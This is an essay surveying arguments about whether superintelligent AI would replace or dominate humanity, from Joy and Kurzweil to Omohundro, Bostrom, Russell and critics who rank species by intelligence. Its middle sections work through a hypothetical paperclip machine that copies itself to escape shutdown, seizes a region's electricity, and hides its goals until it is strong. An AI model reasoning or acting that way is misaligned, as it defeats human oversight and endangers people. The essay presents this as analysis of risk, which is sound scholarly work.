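The philosopher David Pearce thought the biological part would continue to matter. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), he wrote that humanity's fate was more likely to be "symbiosis with AI followed by metamorphosis, not simple replacement". He expected people to rewrite their own genes with the help of AI. He also believed that digital computers have no experiences, and that any conscious successor would therefore need an organic core. If consciousness does something useful that digital machines can't, a slow brain could remain valuable alongside a fast implant. Otherwise, competition would give people no reason to keep the organic core.

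Merging also does not help people who refuse it, so Kurzweil's answer to the fear of replacement works best for willing people whose implants are already trustworthy.

### Bill Joy's case for giving up research

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998 and left with part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. It disturbed him, and he gave his reasons in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), a long essay in *Wired*.

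Joy was most troubled by a passage Kurzweil had quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Kaczynski argued that machines could gain control without seizing it or being deliberately given it. People would let them make more and more decisions because the results were better, until the system was too complicated for humans to run and turning it off "would amount to suicide". If humans did keep control, it would belong to a tiny elite that no longer needed everyone else. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning.

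Joy's own argument was that robots, engineered organisms and molecule-sized machines could all copy themselves, so a single mistake or malicious act could spread without limit. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities, whereas the new technologies might require only knowledge. He expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought would be enough for Moravec's and Kurzweil's plans. He was "very uncomfortable" that his own work might help to build humanity's replacement. Over 20 years of trying to make computers reliable, he had come to think that people overestimate their ability to design things.

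Joy considered two ways to live with the danger. Some people could move into space, but most would stay behind, and the technologies might follow those who left. Engineers could build defences, such as the planet-wide nanotechnology "immune system" that Eric Drexler had proposed, but it might attack the life it was supposed to protect. That left what he called relinquishment, which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and not pursuing some kinds of knowledge.

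Joy's precedent was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons, followed by the international conventions against biological and chemical weapons. The precedent is imperfect, because the Soviet Union joined the biological weapons convention and then violated it with a large secret programme. Joy admitted that robots and genetic engineering would be harder to control than weapons because companies would want to sell them. He proposed inspections on an unprecedented scale and a code of ethics under which scientists would refuse dangerous work and report others who did it.

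Most of Joy's critics thought his proposal could not work. Kurzweil shared many of Joy's fears but argued that bans on whole fields would drive research underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people. The philosopher Max More, in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), added that a partial ban would be worse than none because it would disarm the people who obeyed it. This is a serious problem if the dangerous work can be done without large facilities, as Joy assumed, because a small laboratory could then evade the ban. It is less serious if the work needs large facilities that inspectors can find.

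Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which engineers would give up only particular designs, such as machines that can reproduce in the wild. Another safeguard would prevent unauthorized copying by making each machine fetch the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server. These rules are sensible for simple machines, but a machine that can write programs better than its makers might not need the server. The rules therefore offer least protection against the robots that Joy feared would replace humanity.

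Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up. He estimated the damage they did at less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit people got from computers and networks, and he expected society to respond much more vigorously to anything deadly. But antivirus engineers are cleverer than the viruses and can learn from each outbreak. People defending against a superhuman machine would be less clever than it, and they would have no chance to learn if it killed everyone the first time.

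More also thought relinquishment was wrong in itself. Billions of people suffer from diseases that the technologies might cure, and he called ageing and death the "serial extinction of humanity". That harm is real, and Joy treats it rather lightly in his essay. However, when people die one at a time, others live on, whereas extinction would leave no survivors and prevent later generations from existing. More also wrote that "mere survival" was not enough, so relinquishment might be the wrong choice even if it improved humanity's odds. A person may reasonably take that risk with their own life, but More was recommending it for everybody.

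In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid argued that Joy had left society out of his account. Futurists in the 1950s, they recalled, had expected a nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators and treaties had slowed nuclear power almost to a halt. Consumers were now doing the same to genetically modified food. They compared Joy to Thomas Malthus, whose warning of starvation had, in their view, helped to prevent it.

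This undermines the claim that nobody can stop a technology, but it also supports Joy, who was trying to provoke such resistance. Brown and Duguid complained that he had thought little about how to respond to the dangers he described, which is unfair because his essay discusses treaties, inspections and professional ethics at length. They also reassured readers that robots could not learn "in any significant way". That was a fair description of robots in 2000, but it gave no reason to expect the same of later machines.

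Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, denied that anyone could make the judgments Joy wanted. In excerpts published by the Foresight Institute as *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he pointed out that people still can't agree whether cars have been good for society. But people can rule out certain risks without weighing all of a technology's benefits and harms. Governments gave up germ weapons, for example, without first working out everything else that microbiology might do.

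### Bad software and the language of Revelation

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, thought that Joy and Kurzweil were both too impressed by computers. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) attacked a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism". Its adherents thought that people were only patterns of information, that something like Darwinian evolution explained all creativity, and that faster hardware would bring better software. These beliefs made it easy to believe that computers would overwhelm humanity in about 2020.

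Lanier's main objection was that software was not getting better. Ten years earlier, his laptop had needed an hour to index his files. His new one was far faster but had to run overnight, because he had more files and the work had grown faster than their number. If the work increases with the square of the amount of data, for example, a computer 100 times as fast can handle only ten times as much data in the same time. Large programs were also brittle and full of old code that nobody dared to change, and Lanier joked that a Windows crash would save humanity from the robots.

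Lanier considered whether a neural network might grow until it could rewrite its own operating system. He doubted it, because in every system he knew of, the parts that changed quickly could not change very much. Germs adapt to a new drug within years but would take ages to evolve into owls. He had called bad software "the best insurance our species has". His argument was reasonable in 2000, but neural networks have since learned to write software.

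Lanier's other argument does not depend on any forecast. He expected huge and sudden changes, but he held that particular people would be responsible for them, and that treating technology as autonomous was "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy". An engineer who believes that machines will take over no matter what anyone does has no reason to build them carefully. But people can be responsible for something they cannot control, as the settlers who released rabbits in Australia were for the rabbits' spread.

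Lanier also compared these beliefs to a religion, complete with an end of the world. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, later worked out the comparison in detail. As Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, summarized it, Moravec and Kurzweil borrowed the structure of their forecasts from Jewish and Christian texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation:

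- The world divides into two parts, mind and body, and the body is the inferior one.
- Believers feel alienated in their present condition, because brains learn slowly and bodies die.
- A glorious new world is coming, in which minds spread through the universe. Moravec called this the "Mind Fire", and Kurzweil described the universe "waking up".
- People enter the new world by exchanging their mortal bodies for better ones.

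Both Revelation and the forecasts end history in two stages. In Revelation, Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God replaces the old world. In the forecasts, robots create a paradise on Earth before something else replaces biological life.

The resemblance may explain why these ideas attract people and why they so often appear together, although fast computers do not imply that anyone will live forever. It is also a reason to check the comforting parts with special care, such as Moravec's hope that machines would resurrect the dead, for which he had very little evidence.

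The comparison with scripture cannot show that the forecasts are false. The price of computing fell regardless of whatever influence scripture had on Moravec and Kurzweil, and a person can believe something true for bad reasons. The comparison also fits people who disagree with each other, so it cannot settle which of them is right. Joy's essay warned of extinction and called for a kind of repentance. If resembling the Book of Revelation were evidence against a forecast, it would count against his fears as well as Kurzweil's hopes.

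### Yudkowsky changes his mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, at first firmly believed in succession. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, he wrote, "Our role in the cosmos is to become or create our successors" (Yudkowsky, 1999). He thought nobody would dispute that something smarter than humans might appear within a few million years, so people might as well accept that it could come sooner, through AI. Like Farmer and Belin's remark that no species has lasted for ever, this argument gives no reason to welcome replacement now.

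In those years he thought that a superintelligence, a mind far beyond the human level in nearly every field, would do the right thing without anyone having to arrange it. If some things were truly worth doing, he reasoned, a smarter mind would be better at discovering them and would then do them. If nothing was worth doing, nobody had anything to lose. He concluded that the best plan was to build such a mind quickly and let it choose its own goals.

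He assumed that discovering what is right leads a mind to do it. He also treated intelligence as including the wisdom to judge between goals. This is a natural way to think about people, because a clever person who pursues a worthless aim seems foolish.

Yudkowsky gave up the idea gradually. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) already treated the differences between human and machine psychology as something designers could influence. But he recalled in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) that he had still recommended a friendly design mainly as a precaution. He was not yet sure that a superintelligence could devote itself to something as pointless as filling the universe with paperclips.

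He dated the decisive change to around 2003, though he was unsure of the order of events. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, which designs animals without foresight. Then he tried to write a science fiction story about a physical effect that forced certain outcomes. If C had to happen, then B had to happen to bring it about, and A had to happen to bring about B. The effect steered events without thought or evolution.

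He saw that each of the three examples was what he called an optimization process, something that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". He then pictured an AI in the same way. One part predicts what each action would lead to, another scores the results, and the machine takes the action whose result scores highest. A better predictor makes the machine more effective but does not change which results score highly. Nothing in such a machine would detect that its goal was bad unless the goal itself gave it a reason to.

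Yudkowsky then concluded that an AI he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity for nothing. To the extent that the design made sense, the AI would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use".

Yudkowsky's account is a memoir written years later, and an analogy changed his mind, not an experiment. A critic could object that he had redefined intelligence as skill at steering towards a target, which makes it compatible with any target by definition. Perhaps nobody can build a mind with that much skill that lacks wisdom. Yudkowsky would have to show that the scoring part and the predicting part can be separate in a working machine. But his old view needed the much stronger assumption that they are never separate.

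### How a machine could do harm without malice

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, extended this picture in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that machines with very different goals would tend to want some of the same things, because these things help with almost any goal. Writers now call them instrumental goals:

- It should keep running, because it can't achieve much once someone has switched it off.
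- It should keep its present goals, because a future version with different ones would work towards something else.
- It should improve itself, because a more capable version would achieve more.
- It should acquire resources, because energy, materials and computers are useful for nearly everything.

Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) illustrated the case for a machine keeping its goals with a human example in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. If Gandhi were offered a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it because he doesn't want people to die. The same reasoning counts against de Garis's idea that machines would change their deepest values at random, but it also means that a machine with bad values would refuse to let anyone correct them.

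In 1998, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that machines would have whatever values their makers gave them. He made the point more general in *Superintelligence* (2014). His orthogonality thesis ("orthogonal" here means independent) holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with "more or less any final goal" (quoted in Agar, *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, 2016).

Suppose a company builds a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It has enough steel and power to make 50 million, but there is a 20 percent chance that its owners will switch it off before it starts. It can copy itself to another computer, which would use up the resources for 1 million paperclips but cut that risk to 1 percent. It can also take over the region's electricity supply, which would let it make 500 million. Any plan that fails produces none. These figures are invented,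 but Omohundro's argument assumes that a machine would compare its options in this way, by how many paperclips each is likely to produce.

| Plan | Paperclips if it works | Chance of working | Expected paperclips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make paperclips and leave the off switch alone | 50 million | 80% | 40 million |
| Copy itself first | 49 million | 99% | 48.5 million |
| Copy itself, then take the region's electricity | 500 million | 90% | 450 million |

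The machine picks the last plan. The hospitals lose power and patients die, but the machine isn't angry with them and gains nothing from their deaths. The table omits the deaths because they don't affect the number of paperclips. Agar quotes Yudkowsky's version of this point, that "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

Now suppose the machine is weaker and has only a 5 percent chance of taking the electricity. The last plan would then yield 25 million paperclips on average, so the machine copies itself and otherwise does its job. With the same goal, it would try to take the region's electricity once its chance of success rose above 48.5/500, or about one in ten. This is why Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful. A machine's good behaviour while it is weak is only limited evidence of how a strong one will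 behave.

A kinder-sounding goal might not help. Bostrom imagined telling a superintelligence to make people smile, and it paralyses their faces into permanent grins. In a later dispute over *Varieties of Doom*, an essay on the website LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that Bostrom expected a superintelligence to understand what people had meant but not to care. The dispute was about whether he had also assumed that weaker machines would not understand. This matters for safety because if a machine understands people's intentions while they can still change its goals, they have a chance to make those intentions its goal.

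### Would a wiser successor be kind?

Farmer and Belin had hoped that great intelligence might lead to "enlightened behavior". The arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom show that a "wiser" machine could be one that is better at working out how to get results or one that cares about the right things. A machine that is wiser only in the first sense might or might not be kind, so the arguments neither rule out enlightened behavior nor show that machines will be cruel. A machine that cares about the right things would be kind, but nobody can infer that it does from its scientific or military ability.

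Instrumental goals make the gap more dangerous. Even a successor that was merely indifferent to humanity could threaten its survival, because the machine might have other uses for the land and the sources of energy and food that people need. De Garis had only touched on this motive for taking resources, and Omohundro explained why nearly any ambitious machine might have it.

Yudkowsky and colleagues still wanted a successor with better values than people have now. They did not want to lock in present values, noting that an AI with the moral views of 1800 might today be fighting to bring back slavery. They suggested building a machine that does what people would ask for if they knew more and had thought about it longer, so that its values would improve by design.

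The orthogonality thesis faces an old philosophical objection. David Hume thought that reason only tells people how to get what they want, while Immanuel Kant thought that reason itself requires them to act morally. David Chalmers' 2010 paper "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" notes that if Kant was right, values may not be independent of intelligence. A sufficiently rational machine might then recognize that it must not kill people to make paperclips.

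Kant may have been right that a fully rational being would be moral, but the paperclip machine needs very little of what he meant by reason. It only has to predict how many paperclips each of its plans would produce and compare the totals, which it can do without accepting a moral argument. A Kantian could reply that such a machine is not fully rational. It could still be better than people at engineering, strategy and persuasion, which would be enough to defeat them. Kant's view therefore gives some hope about a fully rational successor, but it doesn't establish that the first machine able to take over would be one.

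Agar's objection is more practical, and it applies mainly to the argument from instrumental goals. He accepted that people could do little about a superintelligence that wanted them dead, but pointed out that this does not make one likely. He expected machines to gradually become capable of acting in the world. Early ones would be clumsy, so any bad goals would show in small ways, such as a cleaning robot ramming people, and engineers could correct them. By the time machines were powerful, there would be many of them, and they would restrain any that misbehaved, as human communities do.

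Agar expected the paperclip machine's makers to repair its goal early, and other machines to keep its chance of success below one in ten. Hiding a bad goal takes skill, and a clumsy machine would sometimes do it badly, which weakens the objection that a bad machine would hide its goals. But engineers might train the machine to lie better by punishing its clumsy lies, or they might sell a profitable product before they understood its faults. The other machines would be a poor safeguard if they were copies with the same goal. Agar thought the remaining risk was very small and worth taking for benefits such as cancer treatments, but he did not estimate how often engineers would fail to notice a bad goal in time.

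## Would the next most intelligent species be harmless?

Kevin Warwick argued in 1997 that humans dominate the Earth because they are the most intelligent species, so more intelligent machines would dominate humans. Other writers argue that ranking species by intelligence gives no reason to think a species more intelligent than humans would harm us. This ranking objection appeals to people who distrust technical arguments about a machine's goals, because it relies only on animals that anyone can observe.

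People use the objection to make three claims: that danger does not rise with intelligence, that smarter animals do not generally dominate, and that intelligence cannot be ranked on a single scale, so nothing could be "next".

### Danger and intelligence among animals

It is unclear who first made the objection. Steve Grand, the British designer of the artificial life game *Creatures*, came close to it in January 2000. *From Tamagatchis to Terminator* (Schofield, 2000) presented his views alongside Hugo de Garis's fear of a battle for "species dominance". Grand answered that intelligent machines would be "just another life form", and that millions of other species had not taken over the world. He repeated the point in *The emotional machine*, a Salon interview from a few months after the September 2001 attacks. If somebody discovered a new monkey in Borneo, he said, the newspapers would not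 ask whether monkeys were about to take over.

Grand did not rank the species, and a monkey is a poor comparison because monkeys are known to be less capable than people. In the same interview, he said that humans had killed off large numbers of living things. Humans are one of the millions of species he mentioned, and they have done roughly what people fear from machines.

In Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety* (2017), the evolutionary psychologist Edward Clint pointed out that pandas, three-toed sloths and baleen whales are all vastly smarter than wasps and venomous centipedes. Predators may tend to have bigger brains than grazers, since hunting is harder than eating grass, but he did not think this meant that intelligence itself causes aggression.

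Six animals that live in the forests of central Africa provide a small test. Their ranking by intelligence is rough, and a biologist could reasonably put the elephant above the chimpanzee.

| Animal, most intelligent first | Harm to people | Harm to the other animals in the table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | Kills hundreds of thousands a year in murders and wars | Kills all of them, and has greatly reduced chimpanzees and elephants by hunting and clearing forest |
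| Chimpanzee | Attacks people occasionally | Hunts young duikers |
| Elephant | Kills some people and raids crops | Little |
| Leopard | Attacks people occasionally | Kills duikers and sometimes chimpanzees |
| Duiker, a small antelope | Almost none | Almost none |
| Mosquito | Spreads malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year | Bites them and spreads disease |

Clint is right about the five animals below humans. The mosquito has by far the smallest brain and kills the most people, while the chimpanzee kills hardly anyone.

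But suppose somebody covers the top row, which is for humans, and uses the other five to predict how the next most intelligent species will treat those below it. Finding no trend, they would expect another fairly harmless animal, and they would be badly wrong about humans.

Humans are only one case, of course. A standard way to reason from a short record is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened *s* times in *n* tries, the rule puts the chance that it happens next time at

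(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

The table has five steps from one species to the next, and one of those steps produced a species that dominates most of the others, so the rule gives 2/7, or about 29 percent, for the step from humans to machines. Expanding the table to 50 species with animals such as beetles and shrews would make 49 steps and lower the estimate to 2/51, or about 4 percent. Adding species to the table doesn't make AI safer, so neither figure means much. A machine more intelligent than humans lies outside the data, and the ranking gives no good reason to call it either harmless or dangerous.

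Clever animals are also less dangerous to people because people control them. Farmers fence out elephants and shoot leopards, and the British killed off their wolves. People could do this because they were more capable than the animals, so their safety from animals is a poor guide to how safe they would be from something more capable than themselves.

Clint's better argument does not depend on the ranking. Breeders made dogs both tamer and, in some ways, smarter, and he expected engineers to shape AI in the same way. Aggression is a complex adaptation that takes evolution thousands of years to produce, so he did not think it would appear in a machine by accident. He thought a very powerful AI could have "the temperament of a panda bear".

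This is a good reason to think that a clever and gentle machine is possible. Whether people would get one depends on how well they can notice and correct faults. A breeder can stop breeding from a dog that bites, and no dog has ever understood what the breeder was looking for and behaved accordingly, but a clever machine might. Even a gentle machine could do great harm by using resources that people need.

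Clint explained the fear of AI as a leftover of humanity's violent past, when strangers were often dangerous. People imagine aliens who cross the galaxy to plunder the Earth, and ghosts who turn vicious just because they have died. He compared the fear to the sweaty palms people get on the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon, even though they are safe. He may be right about why frightening stories about AI are so popular. But people know the walkway is safe because engineers worked out how much weight it could bear, and nobody has done anything similar for a superhuman machine.

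Grand thought people should worry more about stupid machines than clever ones. Igor Aleksander, an emeritus professor at Imperial College London, agreed with him in Times Higher Education's *Man in the street sheds light on AI* (2004). That was sensible advice about the machines of 2004. A stupid machine in charge of missiles can do terrible damage, but people can prevent this by not putting it in charge of them. That precaution is less reliable against a machine that could find a way to take control of missiles itself.

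### When the smarter animal loses

*Superintelligence* and similar works often compare the gap between machines and humans to the gap between humans and chimpanzees. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an essay on an online forum, says the comparison needs more than one example. Chimpanzees are smarter than the leopards and lions they live alongside, but they do not control these cats, which quite often kill them. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a wiki page from a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the example of elephants, which are much more intelligent than moths but do not obviously dominate them.

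The moths are a weak example because elephants and moths want different things and seldom come into conflict. Chimpanzees and leopards do, and the smarter animal often loses. Intelligence alone is therefore not enough for dominance. This is a real problem for Warwick, who inferred dominance directly from intelligence.

The essay's author suspects that a qualitative difference separates humans from other animals and lets humans dominate them. There might or might not be a similar divide between humans and future machines, so the essay leaves open whether smarter machines would dominate us. Readers proposed explanations for the first divide, including language, stored food and the ability to make weapons better than teeth and claws. If weapons made the difference, a chimpanzee gains little from being smarter than a leopard because it is not smart enough to make a gun.

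Such a threshold would limit what we can learn from other animals. Chimpanzees, leopards, elephants and moths are all below it, whereas a machine that could design weapons and organize a company would be above it, as humans are. The closest thing to a contest between two species above the threshold is the meeting of modern humans and Neanderthals. Nick Bostrom, in a 2015 remark that AI Impacts reproduces, asked why the Neanderthals had not flicked "the off switch to humanity", and answered that humans can anticipate threats and plan around them. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours, made tools and used fire. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into Europe. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and the two groups had children together, so it is hard to count the disappearance as a victory for the more intelligent species.

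One of the essay's readers thought that comparisons with chess and Go had misled people about conflict. In those games one player's loss is the other's gain, but most real conflicts can leave both sides worse off. In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced a simple model to explain why stags often yield to a rival instead of fighting. Two animals want a prize worth *V*, and losing a serious fight costs *C*. "Hawks" always fight, while "doves" give way to hawks and share with other doves. When *C* is greater than *V*, natural selection leads to a stable mixture in which the proportion of hawks is

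*V* / *C*.

If winning the prize gains an animal 2 points and an injury loses it 10, only a fifth of the animals are hawks. Cleverness can even be a handicap in such contests. When two drivers speed towards each other, one who obviously cannot steer forces a sensible opponent to swerve.

The model gives some reason to hope for peace between humans and machines, as long as each side could badly hurt the other. If the stronger side would lose less in a fight than the prize is worth, then in the model fighting is always the better strategy and no doves remain. Loggers who want a chimpanzee's forest are in roughly that position, because the chimpanzees can do almost nothing to stop them.

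### LeCun's orangutans

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put forward the best-known version of this argument on social media in 2023. The Decoder's *'Apex species'* reported that he had no doubt AI would eventually be more intelligent than humans in every domain. He still expected humans to remain the "apex species", meaning the one that sets the agenda. He argued that the smartest people do not generally run companies or countries, and that many don't want to. LeCun attributed the desire to dominate to life in a social hierarchy. Chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have it, but orangutans, clever and mostly solitary, do not. He therefore expected people to design highly intelligent AI that would work for them without wanting to take charge.

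Elephants support part of this argument. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had written in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article, that female Asian elephants live in close groups with no clear hierarchy, while males frequently fight for dominance. If males and females are about equally intelligent, intelligence can't explain the difference. They thought testosterone was a better explanation, and added that machines would lack a survival instinct because they had not evolved. But they also acknowledged that male orangutans sometimes fight over females, which slightly weakens the contrast between social and solitary animals.

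Loggers and palm oil growers have cleared much of the orangutans' forest in Borneo and Sumatra. They wanted timber and land, not to rule over orangutans, and most of them probably never thought about orangutans at all. LeCun showed that a very intelligent creature may have no urge to dominate, but people took the orangutans' forest without needing that urge.

The comparison with office staff has a similar weakness. Advisers may be cleverer than the politician they work for, but usually not by so much that the politician can't follow their reasoning, and rival advisers can point out mistakes. Even with these safeguards, servants have sometimes taken over. The kings of the Franks left more and more of their government to their chief official, the mayor of the palace. The mayors had been deciding policy for generations when one of them deposed the king in 751 and took the crown.

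People could lose control in the same gradual way to machines with no ambition, by acting on advice they could not check. Humans would then no longer be the apex species by LeCun's own definition. To show that humans would keep that position, he would have to establish that engineers can build machines that stay obedient and leave people able to overrule them. This may be possible, but the behaviour of orangutans is not evidence that it is.

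### Whether intelligence has a single scale

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) rejected the ranking altogether. He asked how anyone would rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a blue whale by intelligence. He wrote that there are many measures of different mental abilities, but no single measure that would settle the order. A squirrel remembers where it put thousands of acorns, which no human could do, and a calculator is far better than people at arithmetic. He concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

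Kelly expected AI to develop into many kinds of minds with different strengths. Engineers have to make trade-offs, so a mind that could do everything would do each thing less well than a specialist. He also saw no evidence that intelligence can increase without limit and asked why humans could not already be at the maximum.

Bostrom called humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", a line quoted in How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots*. Evolution works in small steps, and humans began to build cities very soon, by its standards, after they became able to. The first species intelligent enough to start a civilization is more likely to be just above that threshold than near the highest possible level. This suggests that greater intelligence than ours is possible, although it does not show how easily anyone could build a machine that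 has it.

Kelly's claim about meaninglessness goes too far. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), compares intelligence to playing centre field in baseball. The job requires running, throwing, hitting and judging pitches, so there is no single "centre fielding" ability. Yet every professional centre fielder is better than the author at all of these things, and therefore plainly better at the job.

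Suppose people score minds from 0 to 10 on memory, planning and persuasion. A human gets 3, 6 and 5, and a machine gets 9, 4 and 7. Which is smarter depends on how much weight planning gets, and there may be no right answer. But if the machine gets 9, 8 and 7, it is smarter whatever the weights. So some minds can be smarter than others even if most pairs cannot be ranked.

A commenter on the Princeton reply correctly objected that people know what skills a centre fielder needs but have no agreed list for intelligence, so nobody can check that a machine is better at everything on it. But a machine doesn't have to be better at everything to take control. Chimpanzees do better than people on some tests of working memory, and Kelly's squirrels are better at finding acorns, but people still decide what happens to the forests where these animals live.

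The relevant abilities are those that determine who is in control. The AI researcher Richard Ngo described them in 2020, in a passage that AI Impacts quotes, as "the types of tasks by which we maintain and exert that control". They probably include strategy, engineering and persuasion. People can ask whether a machine is better than humans at these tasks without deciding whether it is more intelligent overall.

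In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel make a more careful case against a single scale of intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. There are a huge number of possible goals and environments, with no neutral way to weigh them against each other. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another equally plausible formula would give a very different number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that humans look less general than people like to think, since most human plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space.

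Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human thinking "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to remain "strange", with superhuman abilities alongside errors that few people would ever make. Their main example is image-recognition software. Researchers can alter an image in ways no person would notice and make the software give a ridiculous answer. Some critics took this as proof that the software understands nothing, but in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that such programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the software's mistakes to optical illusions, which also produce absurd errors but don't lead anyone to conclude that humans are stupid.

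A strange intelligence could make a mistake no child would make and still be far better than any human at planning a campaign. This undermines the common reassurance that such a mistake places a machine below a child on a ladder of intelligence, leaving people time to prepare. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, following the philosopher Susan Schneider, warn that people who wait for machines to become humanlike first may be caught off guard.

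They also doubt that any one system will outperform humans at virtually everything, since machines work so differently from people. That is a reason to doubt superintelligence as Bostrom defined it, but it does not rule out a takeover by a machine with some weaknesses.

The lack of a single scale is also a problem for I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, because we cannot say that intelligence grows exponentially if nobody can measure it. Good's argument avoids this problem if it is only about skill at designing machines, which a machine could have even if it were bad at other tasks, such as writing poetry.

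Anyone who accepts the case against a single scale of intelligence has to give up Clint's argument. He reasoned from an order in which pandas rank above wasps to what a smarter machine might be like. If there is no such order, AI can't be next in it, and there is no pattern to show that AI would be gentle. Kelly's argument is a good reply to people who rank species by intelligence and place AI next, whether they expect it to be deadly or harmless.

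### Gorillas and the second species argument

The ranking objection relies on the lower rows of the table. The second species argument relies on the top row. Carlsmith (2024), a philosopher who writes about AI risk, put it in two lines: advanced AI would be like a second species on Earth more powerful than humans, and that is scary. He called this "very far from airtight logic", but he liked it as a short explanation of the danger. The fuller version from AI Impacts runs roughly like this:

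1. When humans and other animals want to use the same land for different purposes, humans generally get their way.
2. They do so because humans have greater cognitive abilities.
3. So if something with greater abilities than humans appears, humans will lose control of the future, and the future will lose most of its value.
4. AI will become that something.

Step 1 is mostly true, although people have long tried to get rid of mosquitoes without success. Step 3 needs more support. It predicts what will happen to humans from a single case, what humans did to other animals. It also assumes that a future under the machines' control would be nearly worthless, but that depends on what the machines would do with it.

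The best-known illustration of the argument comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote in "Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?" (*Scientific American*, 2016) that if gorillas had accidentally created humans, they would probably now wish they hadn't. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019) he named this the "gorilla problem", the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines.

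The problem is about control as well as survival. The mountain gorilla population has grown since the 1980s to more than a thousand, largely because people protect the animals, but the gorillas depend on human governments continuing to do so. If machines looked after humans on the same terms, people might live comfortably and still have no say over their future, which would count as replacement.

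But gorillas had no part in deciding what humans would be like. As Campanella (2024) puts it in *Which AI Risks Matter?*, the human line split from theirs "by pure chance" around ten million years ago. People are building AI on purpose, so they have a chance to decide what it will be like.

Russell thought they could use it. He proposed a machine whose only purpose is to realize human values, but which starts out unsure what those values are and learns about them by watching people's choices. Such a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. Suppose it thinks that a plan has an 80 percent chance of being worth 10 to people and a 20 percent chance of costing them 20. If it simply goes ahead, the expected value is

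0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

If the machine lets a person who knows better switch it off when the plan is bad, it avoids the loss and the expected value rises to 8. The machine therefore does better by its own standard when the switch works.

If the machine were certain that its plan was good, it would gain nothing from letting a person switch it off. If the person often pressed the switch by mistake, the machine might do better by ignoring it. Russell's design is a promising reply to the gorilla problem, but it works only if engineers can build machines that are uncertain whether their plans are good and people remain good enough at judging those plans.

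### Power from culture

Step 2 of the second species argument may also be wrong. Many anthropologists think that humans owe their power mainly to culture accumulated over generations. Joseph Henrich makes this case in *The Secret of Our Success*. He describes European explorers who died in places where local people lived well, because the explorers did not know how to find and prepare the local food. He also describes societies that forgot how to make complex tools such as boats after they became small and isolated. A clever person who grew up among chimpanzees would have very little power over the world.

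The writer David Chapman noted that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. They gained most of their power in the past few thousand years, though their innate intelligence apparently changed little in that time. One reader thought this underestimated early humans, who already depended on cooking and other skills that each generation had to teach the next. The timing is still strong evidence that a better brain was not enough to make humans powerful.

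In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding points out that people make new tools using an enormous collection of existing ones. No engineer, however intelligent, could make a computer chip alone in a forest.

If this is right, a single brilliant machine is less frightening than Warwick or Good supposed, because it could not take over the world by thinking in isolation. Kelly made a related point when he criticized "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Researchers who want to find out how cells age, for example, have to run experiments on living cells, which take months or years however clever the researchers are.

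But machines can use human culture too. A modern language model trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it starts with much of the knowledge that people have written down. One reader of the essay remarked that the same program would not have been much use in 1950, when there was no internet for it to learn from. These models are products of human culture, and they don't need thousands of years to build their own.

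Machines could then add to this knowledge faster than people do. Hans Moravec had already noticed that one robot could send a skill to another like a file. Suppose 1,000 people each discover a useful skill, and each skill takes 100 hours to learn. Someone who studies for 2,000 hours a year can learn 20 skills a year, and would need 50 years to learn them all. If 1,000 machines each discover a skill and can copy it to the others, every machine soon has all 1,000.

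Copying is not always this easy. All copies of a language model start with the same knowledge, but what one copy learns on a job reaches the others only if that copy leaves notes for them or engineers use its experience in further training. Skills may also interfere with each other. But these are engineering problems, and the limits on human learning are much harder to change.

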